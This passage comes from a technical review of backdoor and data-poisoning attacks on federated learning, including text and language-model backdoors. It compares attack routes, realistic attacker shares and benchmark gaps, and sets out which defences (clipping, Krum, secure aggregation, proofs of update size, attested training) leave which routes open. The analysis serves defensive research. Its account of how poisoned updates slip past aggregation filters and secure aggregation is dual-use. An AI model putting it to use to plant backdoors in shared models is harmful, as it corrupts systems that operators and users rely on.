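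On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the fixed patch's success rate with plain averaging eventually fell below 50% after the repeated attack ended. The text backdoors may have lasted longer because of the model, the trigger or the attack. These attackers poisoned all of their data and repeatedly enlarged their updates, so the comparison doesn't show that language models generally retain backdoors longer.

### What a fair comparison has to report

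A benchmark needs four versions of the same attack to separate the effect of enlarging updates from the effect of repeated participation. Dao and colleagues tested defences against two of these versions in their image experiments.

| Participation | Ordinary updates | Enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|
| One round | Not tested | Tested |
| Many rounds | Tested | Not tested |

The missing versions would show, for example, whether norm clipping stops an attacker that enlarges its update every time the server samples it. All four versions should give the attackers the same budget, apart from the number of rounds. A comparison of defences should report that budget for each attack, including how many attackers take part in the same round, since a rule such as Krum can fail when too many attackers do.

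The trigger's success rate before any poisoning is just as important. If an optimised trigger works 60% of the time on a clean model and 65% with a defence, the defence has removed most of the backdoor's effect. The same 65% for a fixed patch would mean the defence had failed. Clean accuracy should come from the same runs and rounds as the attack success rate, and results for filters should include the number of honest clients discarded.

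Researchers also need to state what each side knows. Telling the server how many attackers to expect helps the defence. So does keeping the aggregation rule from the attackers, as in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, because attackers who know the rule can adapt to it. The benchmark's tables give one figure per combination, with no measure of variation between repetitions, so small differences between defences may not mean much.

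Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. *Bkd-FedGNN*, by Liu and colleagues, studied backdoors in graph neural networks and varied 13 factors, including the number of attackers, the time of the attack and the trigger's size and position. This required 1,725 configurations and more than 8,000 tests. Speed therefore limits what researchers can compare. Dao and colleagues report that their software runs a round with 100 CIFAR-10 clients more than seven times as fast as FLPoison, a 2025 benchmark by Heyi Zhang and colleagues, because it trains clients in parallel. Unlike Dao's software, FLPoison also covers data poisoning without a backdoor, such as label flipping.

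## Which routes are open in deployed systems

Most benchmarks start with the attacker already controlling malicious clients. An attacker of a real system has to obtain them, and how depends on the route. Someone could use the data route against a phone keyboard by typing misleading sentences on a phone that takes part in training. The update route requires changing what the training program computes or sends, which normally means breaking the phone's security.

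### What the attacker has to control

In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) call repeated training on poisoned data realistic because it needs no high-privilege access. They consider model replacement less realistic because it usually requires such access.

Research papers often ignore this distinction. *DROP* (2025), a defence paper, assumes that the attacker fully controls every compromised client, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did. An attacker with that much control has no reason to use only one route, so composite attacks are the natural choice for anyone who has broken into a device. Data-only attacks matter mainly because some attackers have not broken into one.

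Some data-only attacks need more access than their class suggests. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that the model a phone uses is different from the one it is helping to train, so an attacker who queries the model in use learns nothing about the one being trained. An attack such as A3FL, which optimises its trigger against the current global model, would require breaking into the device to read that model. An attacker with that access could also alter the device's updates.

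An attacker might also bypass the client and change updates on their way to the server, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*. Authenticated connections should prevent this.

### How many clients an attacker could obtain

Shejwalkar's group, which included two researchers at Google, argued that attack papers assume far too many malicious clients. Some papers assumed that the attacker controlled 25% of clients, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would be 250 million phones. For large fleets of devices, the group proposed limits of 0.1% of clients for an attacker who only poisons data and 0.01% for one who alters updates. On Gboard, that would be a million phones and 100,000 phones. These limits are informed guesses based on earlier surveys and discussions among experts.

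The limit is lower for altered updates because controlling devices is expensive. Buying 100,000 phones at about $25 each and unlocking their operating systems would cost about $2.5 million. An attacker could instead rent a network of infected devices or compromise a popular app, but would then have to avoid anti-malware services and keep the malicious code compatible with an app whose training tasks change often. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that people with such access could make money more directly, such as by stealing login details. An insider at the app's maker might reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably also control the server, which most threat models exclude.

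Farhadkhani and colleagues replied in 2022 that creating fake accounts and feeding them fabricated activity is generally easy on web platforms. Shejwalkar's group had assumed that the operator already keeps out fake clients, and argued that an operator who can't do this should fix the problem before deploying federated learning. The two groups disagree more about whether an attacker needs real phones than about the cost of breaking into them. *XFED* (2026) describes infecting real devices with malware as a more realistic way to gain a significant share of clients than creating fake ones. Each infected device then attacks without communicating with the others.

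### What small shares of attackers can do

Shejwalkar's group tested attacks that only try to lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, false data from 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and altered updates from 0.01% of clients lowered it to 82.9%. (The paper's results for handwritten characters are inconsistent. The introduction reports losses of 2 points from false data and 10 from altered updates, but a later section reports about 5 and 2, respectively.) With a limit on the size of updates, the loss was under one point even when 1% of clients were malicious.

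The results for plain averaging overstate how well the model withstood the attack, because the researchers recorded the highest accuracy it reached in any round. Their update attacker sends an update so large that selecting the attacker once ruins the model and ends its learning. The 82.9% is therefore probably the accuracy the model had reached before the server first selected an attacker. An operator who kept old versions could go back to that model, but the attack would still have harmed the training.

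These experiments also leave out backdoors, so the finding that production systems are "highly robust" does not cover them. In their appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although similar attacks on overall accuracy fail even without a defence.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* tested backdoors in a simulation of 100 clients with uneven data, hardware and connections. The server selected ten clients at random per round, and between 1% and 10% of all clients were malicious. Several backdoors still worked well on CIFAR-10 and on two text datasets. Results on tabular datasets were less consistent. On Texas100, the edge-case attack remained effective, but DBA, Neurotoxin and model replacement did much worse. On another tabular dataset, DBA reached a high success rate when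 one particular share of clients was malicious, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same share, which an operator would notice.

These attackers were stronger in one way and weaker in another than those Shejwalkar's group considered realistic. Even a 1% share is ten times the group's proposed limit for false data and 100 times its limit for altered updates. But the preprint's researchers ruled out enlarging updates, arguing that it damages ordinary accuracy and so gives the attacker away. Model replacement depends on enlargement, so its poor results here are weak evidence about the original attack. The preprint also has unfinished passages, and its results need confirmation.

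### Phones and institutions

The obstacles differ when the clients are a few hospitals or banks. The table compares the two settings, using the client-number ranges given by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

| | Fleet of phones | Group of institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Thousands to billions | 2 to 100 |
| How often the server selects one client | Rarely | Every round |
| Who controls the training software | The app's maker, unless someone breaks into the phone | Each institution |
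| Who could supply false data | The phone's user | A customer, a patient or an employee |
| Who could inspect the data | Only the user | The institution |

Random client selection makes attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round hard to carry out reliably. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* calculates that when ten of 100 clients are selected, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four of the selected clients are malicious.

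The number of clients per round also matters. Suppose a server selects 1,000 phones per round and 0.1% of all phones are malicious. On average, one malicious update arrives per round, as in many of the experiments with ten clients, but it has a weight of 0.1% instead of 10%. In the earlier model of a backdoor as a shift from 0 to 1, with honest training removing 5% of the shift each round, this attacker's shift $b$ levels off where

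$$b = 0.95\,b + 0.001\,(1 - 0.95\,b)$$

which gives about 0.02. An attacker with a weight of 10% would reach about 0.69. If the trigger were so rare that honest training removed only 0.1% of the shift per round, the attacker among the phones would eventually reach 0.5, though that would take well over a thousand rounds. Large fleets therefore protect well against backdoors that honest clients' data contradict, and much less well against backdoors with rare triggers.

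The proposed limits also affect which route is better for the attacker. An attacker who can poison data on ten times as many phones as they could break into will send ten times as many malicious updates by poisoning data. To match this, an attacker who alters updates needs about ten times as much effect from each one. This is easy under plain averaging, since enlarging an update 1,000 times would replace the whole model. If the server limits updates to three times the usual size, enlargement alone is not enough, and poisoning data becomes the stronger route.

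A group of institutions lacks these protections. One dishonest hospital among ten takes part in every round with about a tenth of the weight, which is roughly what many attack papers assume. Shejwalkar and colleagues nonetheless consider altered updates unlikely here, because an outsider would have to stay inside a professionally maintained system for a long time and a member that cheated would risk a breach of contract or criminal charges. This argument is reasonable for most members, but it relies on deterrence. Lian and colleagues count colluding organisations among the realistic attackers, and an organisation that decides to cheat needs no break-in because it runs its own software.

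To test the data route, Shejwalkar's group simulated 50 institutions that trained on data from their users, some of whom supplied false data. Accuracy barely changed, whether the malicious users were spread across the institutions or concentrated in a few. They did not test backdoors here either. An institution can at least look for mislabelled records before training, whereas only the user can check the data on a phone.

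### Secure aggregation and limits on hidden updates

The design an operator chooses can close one route and leave the other open. The table shows how four designs handle three kinds of malicious contribution.

| Design | Enlarged update | Altered update of ordinary size | Update from false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable updates with clipping and filters | Limited | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
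| Secure aggregation alone | Open | Open | Open |
| Secure aggregation with proof of size | Limited | Open | Open |
| Attested or proven training | Blocked if the check works | Blocked if the check works | Open |

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation inadvertently shields poisoned updates because it prevents filters from inspecting them. An attacker who enlarges its updates therefore avoids the main risk of being caught.

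Many systems don't have this problem because they don't use secure aggregation. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, of which seven support secure aggregation and three include a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. Two, IBM's platform and Flower, offer both, but an operator presumably can't use Krum together with standard secure aggregation. The list doesn't show which features operators turn on.

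Zero-knowledge proofs can restore some of the protection lost when secure aggregation hides clients' updates from the server. A client can prove that the norm of its update is within a set limit without revealing the update. This gives the server the benefit of clipping, provided that honest clients first scale down any updates that exceed the limit.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a system that can include such proofs. Each client encrypts its update, and the server adds up the encrypted updates. The clients and server then run a second, much smaller aggregation on the encryption keys, which lets the server decrypt only the total. Clients also prove that they carried out these steps correctly, so a malicious client can't spoil the sum by sending invalid data, but it can still submit any update within the size limit.

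Armadillo needs three rounds of communication for each sum. An earlier system with similar guarantees, ACORN-robust, needs 9 to 13 rounds for 1,000 clients. Ma and colleagues report that their system computes a sum up to 8.9 times as fast, although each client does about 1.6 times as much computation. In their settings, they assume that at most 5% of clients are corrupt and at most 5% drop out.

Like ordinary clipping, a proven limit on update size does little against an attacker who sends a small update in a carefully chosen direction, or against one who trains normally on false data. Catching these attackers would require comparing updates.

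*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a filter based on cosine similarity and a proof that the server applied it correctly. The proof reveals neither the updates nor how many the server rejected, which gives attackers less feedback about where the threshold lies. But the server has to calculate the similarities, so it presumably sees the updates. The proof would then protect clients from a server that cheats and keep their updates private from the public, but not from the server.

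### Checking how a client trained

A stricter approach is to verify the training itself. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, for example, proposes Sentinel, a recorder in trusted hardware that tracks the order in which the training program executes its instructions and monitors important variables. The paper claims low running time and memory overhead on small connected devices. But every client would need suitable hardware, which may exclude older phones.

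Proofs of training would avoid the need for trusted hardware, but they take a lot of computation to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) reports proofs of about 128 bytes that the server can check in milliseconds. The client has to generate the proof, and the time this takes rises significantly with the size of the model. The paper's federated experiment used a model with only 1,000 weights, a millionth of the size of Pythia-1B. It also used the proofs to select clients whose local models performed well, which would not exclude a backdoored model with good accuracy on ordinary inputs.

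For larger models, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs for individual steps of fine-tuning. In a federated system, clients would have to upload cryptographic commitments with their updates, and could also upload a proof for each step. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) observes that practical systems favour lightweight statements to limit the burden on clients. For phones, a proof of an update's size is therefore currently a more realistic requirement than a proof of a whole training run.

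Even perfect verification of the training leaves the data route open. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a data poisoner could hand over its entire dataset and prove that it performed every training step correctly. Signing data at the source would help against fabricated records, but a signature on a photograph proves only which camera took it, so the label could still be wrong. In content moderation, where honest people disagree about the correct label, the poisoner can claim that the data reflect its opinion.

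Verification can still weaken data-only attacks. If clients had to commit to their data before receiving the current model, as the proposal by Boudou and colleagues would allow, an attacker could not optimise its trigger against that model. But phones produce new data all the time, so clients would have to renew these commitments, and each renewal would give the attacker a chance to adapt.

### What a record of incidents could show

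Shejwalkar's group and *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* both base their assessments on simulations and arguments about cost. Shejwalkar's group used public datasets because those of real federated systems are proprietary. Neither study measures how often anyone has tried to poison a deployed system. *XFED* mentions real cases of silent malware, which are evidence that attackers can get onto devices, but not that they have used those devices to poison a shared model.

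A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A successful backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, and only the attacker may know the trigger. With secure aggregation, the operator has no individual updates to examine afterwards. Even a modest loss of accuracy could go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an operator whose model reaches 80% may never learn that it could have reached 85%. Companies also have little reason to publicise attacks they discover.

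Attacks may nonetheless be rare, since people who control many phones have easier ways to make money from the phones. That argument is weaker for the data route, which needs no such control, and for attackers who want influence more than money. An operator could learn more by testing whether its monitoring finds a harmless backdoor planted in a test copy of its own system, with the real rules for selecting clients and a realistic number of them.
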